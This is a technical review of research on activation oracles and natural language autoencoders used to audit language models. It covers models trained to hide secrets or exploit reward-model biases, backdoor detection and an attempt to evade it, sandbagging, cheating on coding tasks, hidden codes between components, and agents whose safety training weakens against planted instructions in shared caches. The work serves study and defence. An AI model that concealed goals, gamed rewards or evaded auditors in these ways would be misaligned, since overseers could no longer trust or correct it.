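Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a passage of web text or chat and must predict the words just before or after it. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are questions about conversations whose system prompt contains an instruction for the assistant's behavior, such as to talk like a pirate. The correct answers come from the text or from existing labels, so nobody needs to know what the activations mean to write the training data.

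To insert an activation $v$, the software adds it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, just after the second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The inserted vector keeps its direction but is scaled to the length of the activation already there. Training then adjusts a LoRA adapter so that the oracle answers correctly. For Qwen3-8B, training took about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

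To collect the training activations, the software switches the adapter off, runs the text through the ordinary model, records the activations, and switches the adapter back on. If an oracle trained this way later makes a mistake about a secretive model, the cause cannot be training on that model's activations.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Each autoencoder contains two copies of the examined model. The verbalizer is a complete copy, while the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it rebuilds. A fresh copy has never received an activation in place of a word, and at first it writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learns to write this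 description from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

After that, the two models train together without example descriptions. If $z$ is the verbalizer's description of an activation $h$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it, training reduces the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

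The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely. A penalty on how far its output drifts helps keep the text readable. The rebuilt activations typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance after the warm start, and they explained 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished autoencoders.

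An autoencoder's training uses the examined model at every point where an outside model could be used. Both halves start from the examined model's weights and train on its activations, and the reward measures how close the reconstruction is to those activations.

| Reader | Starting weights | Activations in training | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle of Karvonen and colleagues | Ordinary model | Ordinary model | Correct answers about a text |
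| "Own" oracle of Bersia and Gaintseva | Ordinary model | Model that hides the word | Correct answers about a text |
| Autoencoder for the misaligned Haiku 3.5 | Misaligned model | Misaligned model | Descriptions that help to rebuild the misaligned model's activations |

The warm start also trains the verbalizers on summaries by Opus 4.5, which writes in short paragraphs with bold topic headings. The verbalizers kept this style throughout their later training, although they weren't rewarded for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries must introduce other, unknown biases too. The style is harmless, and it came from Opus 4.5 rather than the examined model. But it demonstrably passed to a model that reads activations, while most of the evidence on transfer comes from models that don't audit anything.

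### The blind-spot study

Karvonen and colleagues had an ordinary model to train on. A developer who suspects a finished model of hiding something may have only that model, and might expect an oracle trained on its activations to become especially good at reading them. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this expectation in what is still the most direct experiment on whether an examined model can impair its auditor.

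They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to hide a word, with four copies for each of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). For each word, two models were cooperative and gave hints without saying the word, while two were strict and learned to refuse attempts to extract it. One model in each pair was trained only on the word game, and the other was trained on an equal mixture of the game and ordinary chat.

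The researchers trained all the oracles on the same general data that Karvonen and colleagues had used. A leaf oracle learned to answer questions about web pages, reviews and chat logs from the activations that a model hiding the word "leaf" computed while processing them. Its training data did not include the word game. At test time, the researchers collected activations from an examined model's replies and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

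The table gives the share of answers that contained the exact word, averaged over the five words. "Cross" oracles were trained on a model with a different word, and "own" oracles were trained on a model with the same word.

| Examined models | What they were doing | Base oracle | Cross oracle | Own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, game only | Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Cooperative, game only | Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
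| Cooperative, game only | Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Cooperative, game only | Giving a fixed reply, such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Cooperative, half ordinary chat | Giving a hint | 78% | 73% | 66% |
| Strict, game only | Responding to a request for a hint | 44% | 39% | 37% |

Hints are the most favourable case. Averaged over the first four rows, the results are 80%, 44% and 18%. None of the oracles named the word on unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic.

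The researchers supplied the fixed replies themselves, and the text contained no clues, so an oracle could find the word only in the activations. The base oracle found it two times in three, but the cross oracles almost never did. Much of the cross oracles' success with hints may have come from clues in the wording, which an oracle can pick up without detecting the secret itself. Training on any of these secretive models seems to have damaged the oracle's general ability to read secrets, and training on a model with the same secret did further, more specific damage. Even on the fixed replies, where both kinds of oracle nearly always failed, the cross oracles gave "book" an average probability of 0.078, compared with 0.004 for the own oracle.

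According to the appendix, every oracle is an adapter on Qwen3-8B, and the oracles differ only in which model supplied the training activations. The description of the layer-removal experiment also refers to the oracle's underlying weights as base Qwen3-8B. The main text, however, calls an oracle a fine-tuned copy of "the subject model", which suggests that the oracles started from the secretive models. The starting model matters because an oracle that started as a secretive model would have had the habit of hiding from the beginning. Since the oracles started from Qwen3-8B, whatever went wrong came in through the activations.

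### Where the word gets lost

Bersia and Gaintseva looked for the hidden word near the oracle's last layer in two ways. Simple classifiers identified which of the five words the examined model was hiding about 93% of the time in the leaf oracle and 94% in the base oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. Bersia and Gaintseva also applied the oracle's own final step, which turns activations into words, and ranked "leaf" among the roughly 152,000 tokens the oracle can produce. On hints from the cooperative leaf model, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the base oracle, 8,788 in the leaf oracle, and between 15 and 367 in the oracles for the other four words.

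The classifier result is weaker evidence than the ranks, partly because the classifiers used activations averaged over the oracle's whole answer. If the leaf oracle consistently wrote "tree" for leaf-hiding models, a classifier could have learned to associate "tree" with "leaf".

Removing the adapter from layers 18 to 23 of each oracle raised the leaf oracle's average probability for "leaf" from 0.14 to 0.29 and the flag oracle's probability for "flag" from 0.25 to 0.73. On a larger set of hints, the base oracle's probabilities for these words were 0.63 and 0.76. Removing the adapter from the first six layers reduced the probability to almost nothing, so the oracle needs some of its training to read activations.

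This is good evidence that the adapter contributes to the failure, but weaker evidence about how it does so. According to the appendix, the activations enter these oracles at layer 18. Layers 12 to 17 therefore can't have been processing the secret, yet removing the adapter there also raised the probability for all five words, by factors of 1.2 to 2.7. Part of the recovery may come from weakening the adapter in general. One could check this by removing the adapter at the same layers in the base oracle, or in an oracle reading a different word, but the experiment covered only oracles reading their own word, with 20 hints for each.

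In the test with two secrets, a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon" gave hints. The base oracle assigned "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The leaf oracle assigned them 0.011 and 0.239, and the moon oracle 0.069 and 0.143. The two trained oracles are mirror images, as Bersia and Gaintseva describe them, only in comparison with the base oracle. The moon oracle still rated "moon" above "leaf", but it assigned "moon" less than half the probability that the base oracle did, while its probability for "leaf" hardly changed. Influence at run time still can't explain that difference, but the test covered only one pair of words.

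An oracle's confidence does not reliably show whether it has a blind spot. In one example, the leaf oracle gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.86, slightly more than the base oracle's 0.80, while giving "leaf" only 0.28. The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when an oracle spreads its probability over more answers. For strict models asked for a hint, entropy was 3.8 in the base oracle and 0.9 in the own oracles, so the own oracles were much more certain, although they were right slightly less often. The cross oracles were just as certain, at 0.8, so this confidence has little to do with the particular word. For cooperative models, the results were mixed, and own oracles were less certain than the base oracle on hints.

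### Inherited secrecy or a signal the oracle learned to ignore

The oracles trained on the examined model's own activations may have learned to treat the hidden word as background instead of picking up the model's secrecy. Their many unrelated guesses already suggested this.

A simple linear case shows how this could happen. Let $x$ be the strength of "leaf" in an activation. Part of it, $s$, comes from the text, and part, $b$, comes from the secret, so $x = s + b$. The training questions are about the text, so the oracle needs to estimate $s$. If $s$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the best linear estimate is

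$$\hat{s} = \bar{s} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(b)}\,(x - \bar{s} - \bar{b}),$$

where the bars are averages. The oracle subtracts the usual strength of the secret, and if that strength varies, it also gives less weight to whatever is left. This is the right thing to do during training. It becomes a mistake only when somebody asks about the secret. A base oracle has trained on activations where $b$ is zero, so it subtracts nothing.

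For this to explain the results, the secret has to leave a trace on ordinary text. Bersia and Gaintseva measured something close to this by taking the average difference between each secretive model's activations and those of plain Qwen3-8B, translating it into words, and ranking the hidden word. A random word would rank at about 75,000. On unrelated prompts, the cooperative models trained only on the game gave ranks of 352 for "moon", 716 for "wave", 734 for "leaf" and 3,770 for "flag". For models also trained on ordinary chat, every hidden word had a rank below 20,000. For strict models trained only on the game, every word except "flag" had a rank below 29,000.

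The large blind spot appeared under the one training recipe that left a clear trace of most of the words on unrelated text. The strict models refused far more persistently than the cooperative ones, so if oracles inherited secrecy, strict models should have produced the most secretive oracles. Yet on strict models the own oracles scored 37%, almost as high as the cross oracles' 39%. This comparison isn't decisive, because even the base oracle read strict models badly, so the own oracles had less ability to lose.

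The oracle's training also included no examples of the examined model hiding anything, and its correct answers came from texts and labels, so it had no concealment to imitate. Models trained to read activations can develop odd habits even when their training involves no secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained some oracles on two or three million passages to reproduce the words before an activation, then taught them to answer questions. In one test, these oracles tried to reproduce the preceding words instead of answering the question.

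Two details don't fit well. "Book" ranked only about 47,000 on unrelated prompts, but the book oracle still had a substantial blind spot, with 45% recovery on hints compared with 78% for the cross oracles. Perhaps the ranking method works badly for this word, which ranked only 965th even when the model was hinting at it. The signal for the other words is also faint, since the base oracle never named a word from activations on unrelated prompts. A faint signal may be enough to shape training over a million examples, but nobody has shown that it did so here.

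The missing control is a model that always represents the word but has no training to hide it. The simplest version would add a constant steering vector for "leaf" to plain Qwen3-8B, train an oracle on the resulting activations, and then test that oracle on the leaf-hiding model. If it had the same blind spot as the leaf oracle, secrecy would be irrelevant to the blind spot. If it named "leaf" as often as the cross oracles do, the cause would have to be something specific to models that hide a word. A model that hides the word but shows no trace of it outside the game would be a useful test of the opposite case. The models trained partly on ordinary chat come fairly close to this, and their own oracles were only seven points behind the cross oracles on hints.

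The present evidence better supports the explanation that the oracle learned to ignore the signal. That would be a problem for auditing, because an examined model's most general dispositions, such as flattering whoever it is talking to, are the most likely to leave traces in nearly all of its activations. An oracle trained on those activations would have the most opportunity to learn to ignore these traces.

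### An autoencoder that started from a misaligned model

The autoencoder for the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5 had more exposure to the model it examined than any of these oracles, but it still revealed the model's secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both halves of the autoencoder from the misaligned model because they would do the same with a production model. The misaligned model had first learned about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Some were trivial, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers and hide that it was doing so. The verbalizer therefore started with weights that held the secret and had been trained to conceal it.

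The researchers applied the autoencoder at the token that opens the model's reply to each of nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. Terms connected with reward-model bias generally became more common in the descriptions as training went on, with an unexplained spike halfway through.

An audit counted as a success if the report established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. In a typical successful audit, the agent noticed an oddity such as chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the answer, and found descriptions that linked it to "known reward model biases". The verbalizer helped agents connect separate oddities to a common cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number they found. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents in any configuration.

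The result depended on the layer. This autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The outputs of autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but did not connect them to reward models. The researchers also used that later position for the three Claude autoencoders in their general tests. An auditor who did the same, without knowing in advance what was hidden in the model, would probably have missed the root cause. That failure would have looked like a blind spot, but the later layer may simply not contain the information in a form the verbalizer can read.

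The experiment shows that a reader started from a model trained to conceal something does not necessarily conceal the same thing. It can't show whether the starting weights had an effect, because there was no second autoencoder, started from ordinary Haiku 3.5, for comparison. The weights may even have helped by giving the verbalizer its own knowledge of the study. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* documents a related problem, in which the oracle's own knowledge from pretraining dominated its answers on topics that Chinese models censor. Giving the Haiku verbalizer activations from the ordinary model would help separate what it reads in the activations from what it already knows. If it still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

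The different outcomes for the autoencoder and the leaf oracle may also reflect what their training rewards. Ignoring a secret doesn't raise an oracle's training loss if the secret is irrelevant to its training questions. A verbalizer that leaves out something important about an activation makes the reconstruction worse, but only if that information varies from one activation to another. If "leaf" were equally strong in every activation, the reconstructor could learn to add it every time, whether or not the verbalizer mentioned it. The Haiku model's knowledge of reward-model bias seems to have varied across activations, since mentions were most frequent at the token that opens a reply. An autoencoder trained on the leaf-hiding model would be a harder test, and it might well learn to ignore the secret, as the oracle did.

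### Checking the descriptions for hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could in principle develop a private code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. The descriptions would then be a poor guide to what the examined model represents. They might also pass traits to the agent that reads them, or to a later model trained on them, much as lists of numbers did in subliminal learning.

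Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points, and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the exact wording had contained a code, these changes should have made reconstruction much worse. They made it only slightly worse, and the difference did not grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, worsened reconstruction more, but both changes also remove ordinary information.

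This is reasonable evidence that the autoencoders don't depend on a code for much of their performance. But a pattern as faint as those in subliminal learning could still survive in the descriptions without measurably affecting how well the reconstructor works. The risk of a stronger code also grows with training. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved, and the researchers think that enough optimization would probably lead to a hidden code.

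### Detecting a hidden behaviour by imitation

One method of auditing works only if a hidden behaviour fails to transfer. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), take a clean public model, the reference, and train it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Activations are the target of this training, whereas for an oracle they are the input. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$, training minimizes

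$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for prompts where the activations still differ. A useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal processing and get almost no training signal about the backdoor. Prompts that trigger the backdoor, or come close, should therefore produce larger differences.

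In one test, the suspect was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. It was also above that average on prompts that don't activate the backdoor, by about 6 standard deviations when they only mentioned Harry Potter and by 2.7 when they expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise. This second result is more useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. According to *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, it probably occurs because the suspect needs extra computation to recognise a near miss and not quote Voldemort.

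The method produced a signal for all eight backdoored models, with scores of 7 or more on the trigger itself. It also picked out a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The last result is weaker evidence because nearly all of that model's extra training concerned graded tasks, so the method may have detected the training rather than the cheating. Political censorship gave a weaker signal, with scores of 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and only 0.9 for a DeepSeek model. All the examined models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

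Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor into the suspect while keeping its activations close to a clean model's. In the version that best hid the backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 86th among 518 groups of prompts, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. They tested evasion only on this backdoor.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which students acquired traits, and even a backdoor, from unrelated data, because detection requires only that transfer be incomplete. A reference that had partly acquired a suspect's backdoor, as the student with the French backdoor did, would still differ from the suspect when the trigger appeared. The scores therefore show that most of the hidden processing did not carry over, but they don't rule out that some of it did.

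Training the reference to imitate the suspect more closely might transfer more of the backdoor. When the researchers fed the suspect's activations into the reference at every layer during training, the remaining difference on ordinary prompts fell a great deal, but so did the signal from the backdoor. The reference may have started to learn the backdoor's processing, or small errors may have had less chance to build up from layer to layer. Increasing the number of training prompts from 3,000 to 30,000 left the signal broadly stable, which suggests that more data of the same kind does not steadily transfer the backdoor.

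The method's main limitation is that if the suspect's unusual processing also occurs on common prompts, the reference will learn it and the difference between them will disappear. A model that imitates the suspect's activations on ordinary text is therefore unlikely to acquire a narrow backdoor in full, but it probably would acquire a tendency to flatter users in most conversations. Developers who train an auditor this way should worry more about the examined model's common behaviour than about its rarest. In principle, they can check for transfer by comparing the auditor's answers in ordinary conversations before and after training.

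## Feeding activations to an auditor without training it

An auditor whose weights stay fixed can't learn a trait from the model it examines. But it might behave differently while that model's activations are in its input, because an activation oracle receives activations through the same operation that researchers use to steer a model's behaviour.

### The injection formula

Write $r$ for the reader's own activation at a placeholder token and $h$ for an activation from the examined model. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, give the injection as

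$$r' = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

This is the formula of Karvonen and colleagues with an extra number, $s$, that sets the strength and is 1 by default.

In a two-dimensional example, let $r = (3,4)$ and $h = (10,0)$. The length of $r$ is 5, so the software shrinks $h$ to $(5,0)$ and adds it, which gives $r' = (8,4)$. The cosine between the reader's activation and $h$ rises from 0.60 to 0.89. At $s = 2$ the result would be $(13,4)$, with a cosine of 0.96. In a real model the two vectors may start out nearly perpendicular, as unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions usually are. The cosine then rises from about 0 to 0.71 at $s = 1$. In both cases, one addition makes the examined model's activation a large part of the reader's activation at that token.

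Now compare a steering experiment. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, push language models towards chosen words by changing an activation $a$ to

$$a' = a + \alpha\,m\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $m$ is the median length of the activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ is 1. Apart from using a median length instead of the token's own, this is the same formula at the same strength. Torrielli and colleagues point out the likeness themselves and call an oracle a steered model. They locate the difference in the purpose: people who steer a model choose a vector that produces a behaviour, while people who use an oracle add whatever the examined model computed, in order to have it described. The purpose makes no difference to the arithmetic.

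The resemblance is weaker for natural language autoencoders. Their verbalizer receives the activation, multiplied by a fixed number, in place of a token's embedding, so nothing of the verbalizer's own remains at that position. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried this method for oracles on Qwen3-8B and got significantly worse results than with addition, although they didn't formally compare the two.

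### Why a reader gets a smaller dose

The vectors given to an oracle may be as long as those given to a steered model, but the oracle usually gets them in fewer places and has had training that the steered model lacks.

| | Oracle of Torrielli and colleagues | Steering by Murphy and Brostow |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Whatever the examined model computed | A direction for one word |
| Tokens that receive it | Ten placeholders in the prompt | Every token from the 16th onwards in a 128-token passage |
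| Layer | One, near the start of the stack | One, halfway up or near the end |
| Receiver's training | Describing such vectors | None for this purpose |

Adding activations at only one layer probably gives the auditor little protection. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports a small pilot in which a persona vector was added at a single layer at every step of generation. At strength 1, the model answered a question about a sourdough starter in nearly its original voice. At strength 2, it answered fluently in the voice of an anxious novice, and at strength 4, it repeated one word over and over. So changing one layer can be enough to change how a model talks. But the pilot kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, whereas an oracle has activations added only at placeholders in its prompt.

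That difference may matter a lot, because a model can treat a vector in its input as part of what it is shown. Murphy and Brostow demonstrated this in Qwen3-VL-2B, which takes images as input. They used a picture with a dog in each half and added a vector for a different object, such as an elephant, to the patches of one half. In 92% of tests, the model reported the new object in that half alone. They also asked whether the object was alive or had wheels. On 74% of the questions that distinguished the dog from the new object, the model answered as it would for a real picture of the new object. It treated the vector as part of the scene even though it hadn't been trained to describe injected vectors. If a reader treats its placeholders the same way, an activation that represents flattery is part of its input, and it has no particular reason to imitate it. This is an analogy, though, and a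 disposition is much harder to confine to one part of the input than an object is to half a picture.

An ordinary activation is also a weak steering vector for any one trait, because it represents many other things too. If the direction for flattery has a cosine of 0.1 with $h$, injecting $h$ moves the reader a tenth as far in that direction as a pure flattery vector of the same length would.

One common use of oracles removes this protection. To find out what fine-tuning did to a model, Karvonen and colleagues subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and give the oracle the difference. Most of what the prompt contributed cancels out. The formula then rescales the remainder to full length, however small it was. They tested models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports, and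 in one example the oracle identified the financial training from a harmless prompt. The method works well for this purpose, but it also gives the oracle something close to a steering vector for bad advice, and they report only the oracle's answers about that vector.

As auditors improve, they may take in more of the examined model, because some changes that make them more accurate feed in more activations or inject them more strongly. Bauer and colleagues doubled the injection strength and found a slight overall gain, with a more noticeable one on hallucination, where the oracle's score rose from 79% to 85% (higher is better). They also got better results by feeding in five neighbouring layers instead of one, especially on comparisons between models. On questions about why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation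 and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens.

Clearing the context ends the influence of injected activations, however much is injected, but within one conversation that influence can last for several questions. Torrielli and colleagues, for example, asked their oracles for an answer and then for a confidence rating, with the injection active both times.

### Describing a state or taking it on

An oracle's training gives it some practice in describing a trait without adopting it. When a training question is about the tone of an assistant that talks like a pirate, the correct answer is a plain description, so replying like a pirate would increase the oracle's training loss. This practice only covers questions about the activations, so we can't infer from it how the oracle would behave if someone asked it for advice with the same activations in its input.

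Models without such training can describe an injected concept, but the concept can also affect what else they write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude models that they might inject a concept, injected one in some trials, and asked what the models noticed. In successful trials, Opus 4.1 named the concept before it could have inferred it from its own altered output, so it could describe the concept without first drifting towards it. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. But with vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Opus 4.1 also claimed to be having an emotional response. The researchers warn that details like this may be invented, but even an invented emotion is a change in what the model writes.

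The prompt has a large effect on which reaction appears. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar test in which researchers injected a concept into a model's stored computation from earlier text, then asked the model whether anyone had done so. By default, the injection hardly changed the model's answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could notice an injection, the model identified 39.9% of injections, with false alarms in 0.8% of cases. An activation that doesn't affect a reader under its usual audit question might therefore affect it under another.

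A reader's wording often doesn't show whether it is describing a state or expressing it. When the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 wrote of a scenario "designed to manipulate me", the natural interpretation was that it was describing Opus 4.6. But steering can produce similar remarks in a model that isn't describing another model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,000 prompts that steered models along the direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Steering towards tests made the models mention being tested more often, by an amount that varied between models. A verbalizer that has just received an activation containing "this is a test" could be describing that state or expressing it. The difference hardly matters for the audit finding, since the information came from the examined model either way, but it would matter if the reader went on to make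 further judgements in the same context.

There is some evidence that verbalizers closely follow the vector they receive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations of three words of an analogy into one vector and tested whether the verbalizer named the fourth. For analogies where the third word's activation had never evoked the answer by itself, the verbalizer named the answer in 77% to 82% of its descriptions of the combined vector. It was evidently describing that vector, even though the vector had been made by arithmetic.

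### Moving a behaviour from one model to another

An auditor usually shares a base model with the model it examines, so a direction in activation space represents roughly the same thing in both. If the base models differ, researchers first have to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. Experiments with such maps show that a vector can carry a topic or a way of behaving.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors for behaviours including sycophancy, refusal and a survival instinct from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. Each model has an output vector for every token, which it uses to turn its last activation into a word. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models on 100,000 of these output vectors, then used it to move the steering vectors. They tested the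 8B model on questions with two possible answers, one of which displayed the behaviour. In most cases the transferred vector shifted the model's choices much as its own vector did. A map fitted only on vocabulary therefore transferred behaviours, at least as far as multiple-choice questions can measure them.

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, which Murphy and Brostow cite, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also transferred behaviour between models. They trained a map between two models' activations and used it to transfer interventions that removed a backdoor or changed whether the receiving model refused harmful requests.

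*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, transferred only concepts between models. The researchers ran 500,000 text sequences through two models and learned the rotation that best lined up their activations. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B with directions from Gemma 2 2B for topics such as gardening or video games. They measured faithfulness, the share of previously off-topic outputs that steering brings onto the topic. Averaged over five layers, the transferred directions scored 5.6 points below directions computed in Llama itself, about 32 compared with 38. One transferred direction, for "secrets and deception", made Llama write about those topics. An auditor's developers should worry only about directions that make a model keep secrets or deceive, which is a different effect.

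Murphy and Brostow tested both kinds of transfer. For concepts, they fitted a rotation between models of different families on 6,000 words and tried it on 300 others. A steering vector for one word also makes related words more likely, so pushing towards "dog" raises the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared the transferred vector's side effects with those of the receiving model's own vector. The correlation was 0.72 in late layers, which is 92% of what the best unrestricted linear map achieved.

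To test behaviour, they computed vectors for seven character traits in Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen chat models and rotated each vector into the other models. They again fitted the rotation only on words, leaving out any related to the traits. Every trait they could test moved in the right direction, and the average effect was 0.57 times that of the receiver's own vector (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78). This is the clearest evidence in the group that a disposition can pass between unrelated model families as a vector, without any training on the disposition.

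Steering vectors don't always work when transferred between models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), steering between Bulgarian and English in Gemma 2 2B succeeded 31% of the time with the model's own vector and 1% with one from Gemma 2 9B, a model from the same family. Languages more common in the training data transferred better. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal that covered all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Translated vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between translated and own vectors was not significant, and even the models' own vectors hardly beat the baseline, so the study provides little evidence for or against transfer.

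Using a different base model for the auditor prevents most subliminal learning, but it offers less protection at run time. An auditor from another model family needs a map or adapter to read the activations, and one that preserves their meaning well enough to be useful may also transmit dispositions. However, the trait vectors in these experiments were averaged over many replies, which isolates the trait. An auditor seldom receives such a pure signal, except when it is given differences between models.

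### Agents that exchange hidden states

In some multi-agent systems, models pass each other internal states instead of written messages, so the receiver doesn't have to process the same text again. They usually pass the key-value cache, which holds the vectors a model stores for each token at every layer and uses when processing later tokens. The receiver continues from this cache as if it had processed the text itself.

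Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, gave several agents running on Qwen3-4B different parts of the evidence for each question and had a coordinator combine them. When the agents shared caches, the coordinator answered 33.8% of 65 questions correctly, compared with 23.1% when they exchanged only text. Leaving out an essential agent changed 10 of 21 correct answers, which shows that the coordinator used the hidden states. Corrupted states cut its accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7% in one test and moved some answers towards a particular falsehood in others. Each agent also sent a short written statement, but checking these didn't help because a statement could look plausible while the state behind it was corrupt. A check for states of unusual size caught only crude corruption.

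Cryptographic signatures did better, passing all 774 honest states and rejecting all 295 altered ones. But a signature detects only changes made after a state leaves its sender. In an audit, the sender is the examined model, so a signature would only confirm that the activations came from that model.

Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that a receiver often doesn't keep its safety training when it continues from another model's translated cache. One model trained specifically to ignore instructions planted in documents followed 0.4% of them when it read the documents itself. When a smaller model read the documents and passed on its cache, the trained model followed about 30% with most translation methods and 44.2% with the worst. Receiving a cache also made models comply with more harmful requests, even when nobody had tampered with the sender. Within a model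 family, the compliance rate rose by up to 24.6 percentage points.

Baser and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as robust as the sender, which does the reading. If so, the receiver takes on the sender's weaker resistance for as long as it uses the sender's cache, which comes close to disposition transfer at run time. But translation errors could produce a similar result by garbling the representations that the receiver's defences depend on. Repeating the test with the same translator and a sender as hardened as the receiver would help distinguish these explanations. They also found that a small correction to the translated cache restored most of the receiver's refusals, so the damage seems to be concentrated in relatively few directions.

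An oracle is at much less risk than these receivers. It gets a few vectors at one layer and a question about them, while the receivers take over an entire context at every layer and have to act on it. The findings apply more directly to an auditor that continues from the examined model's cache, if anyone builds one.

### Measuring a reader's own behaviour

No published experiment appears to have tested how a reader behaves, beyond what it reports, during or after an injection. The closest is a study by Torrielli and colleagues, which compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence while the injection was active, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each combination. The confidence numbers that the oracles stated were useless, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's were higher on average when its answer was wrong. Ordinary models also state useless numbers, and the injection didn't change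 which methods worked, so the injected activations may not have caused the overconfidence. That is mildly reassuring about confidence, but the study didn't test for flattery, concealment or other traits.

Nief and colleagues showed that patching activations into a clean model could give it a subliminal trait. However, they copied outputs from the entire first half of the layers, and the receiving model wasn't being used to interpret the activations.

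A direct test would require few resources. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of Qwen3-8B to flatter users and another on the same conversations with the flattery removed. They would run both copies on identical transcripts, so that the text can't explain any difference, and inject activations from one or the other into the placeholders of the published oracle for Qwen3-8B. Then, instead of asking about the activations, they would show the oracle a mediocre poem from a user who hopes to publish it and ask for an opinion. The amount of transfer is the oracle's rate of flattery with the first copy's activations minus its rate with the second's. Distinguishing a rate of 15% from one of 10% would take roughly 700 conversations in each condition.

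A few additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- The difference between the two models' activations should go in as a separate condition, since it is the strongest realistic dose. If even this has no effect, ordinary activations are unlikely to.
- Plain Qwen3-8B, without the oracle's adapter, should get the same injections. If it starts flattering and the oracle doesn't, training to describe activations provides real protection.
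- The strength $s$ should vary from 0 to the point where the text breaks down, because a trait might appear only just above the usual setting.
- After each trial, the experimenters should clear the context and ask again. Any effect that remained would point to a mistake in the set-up.

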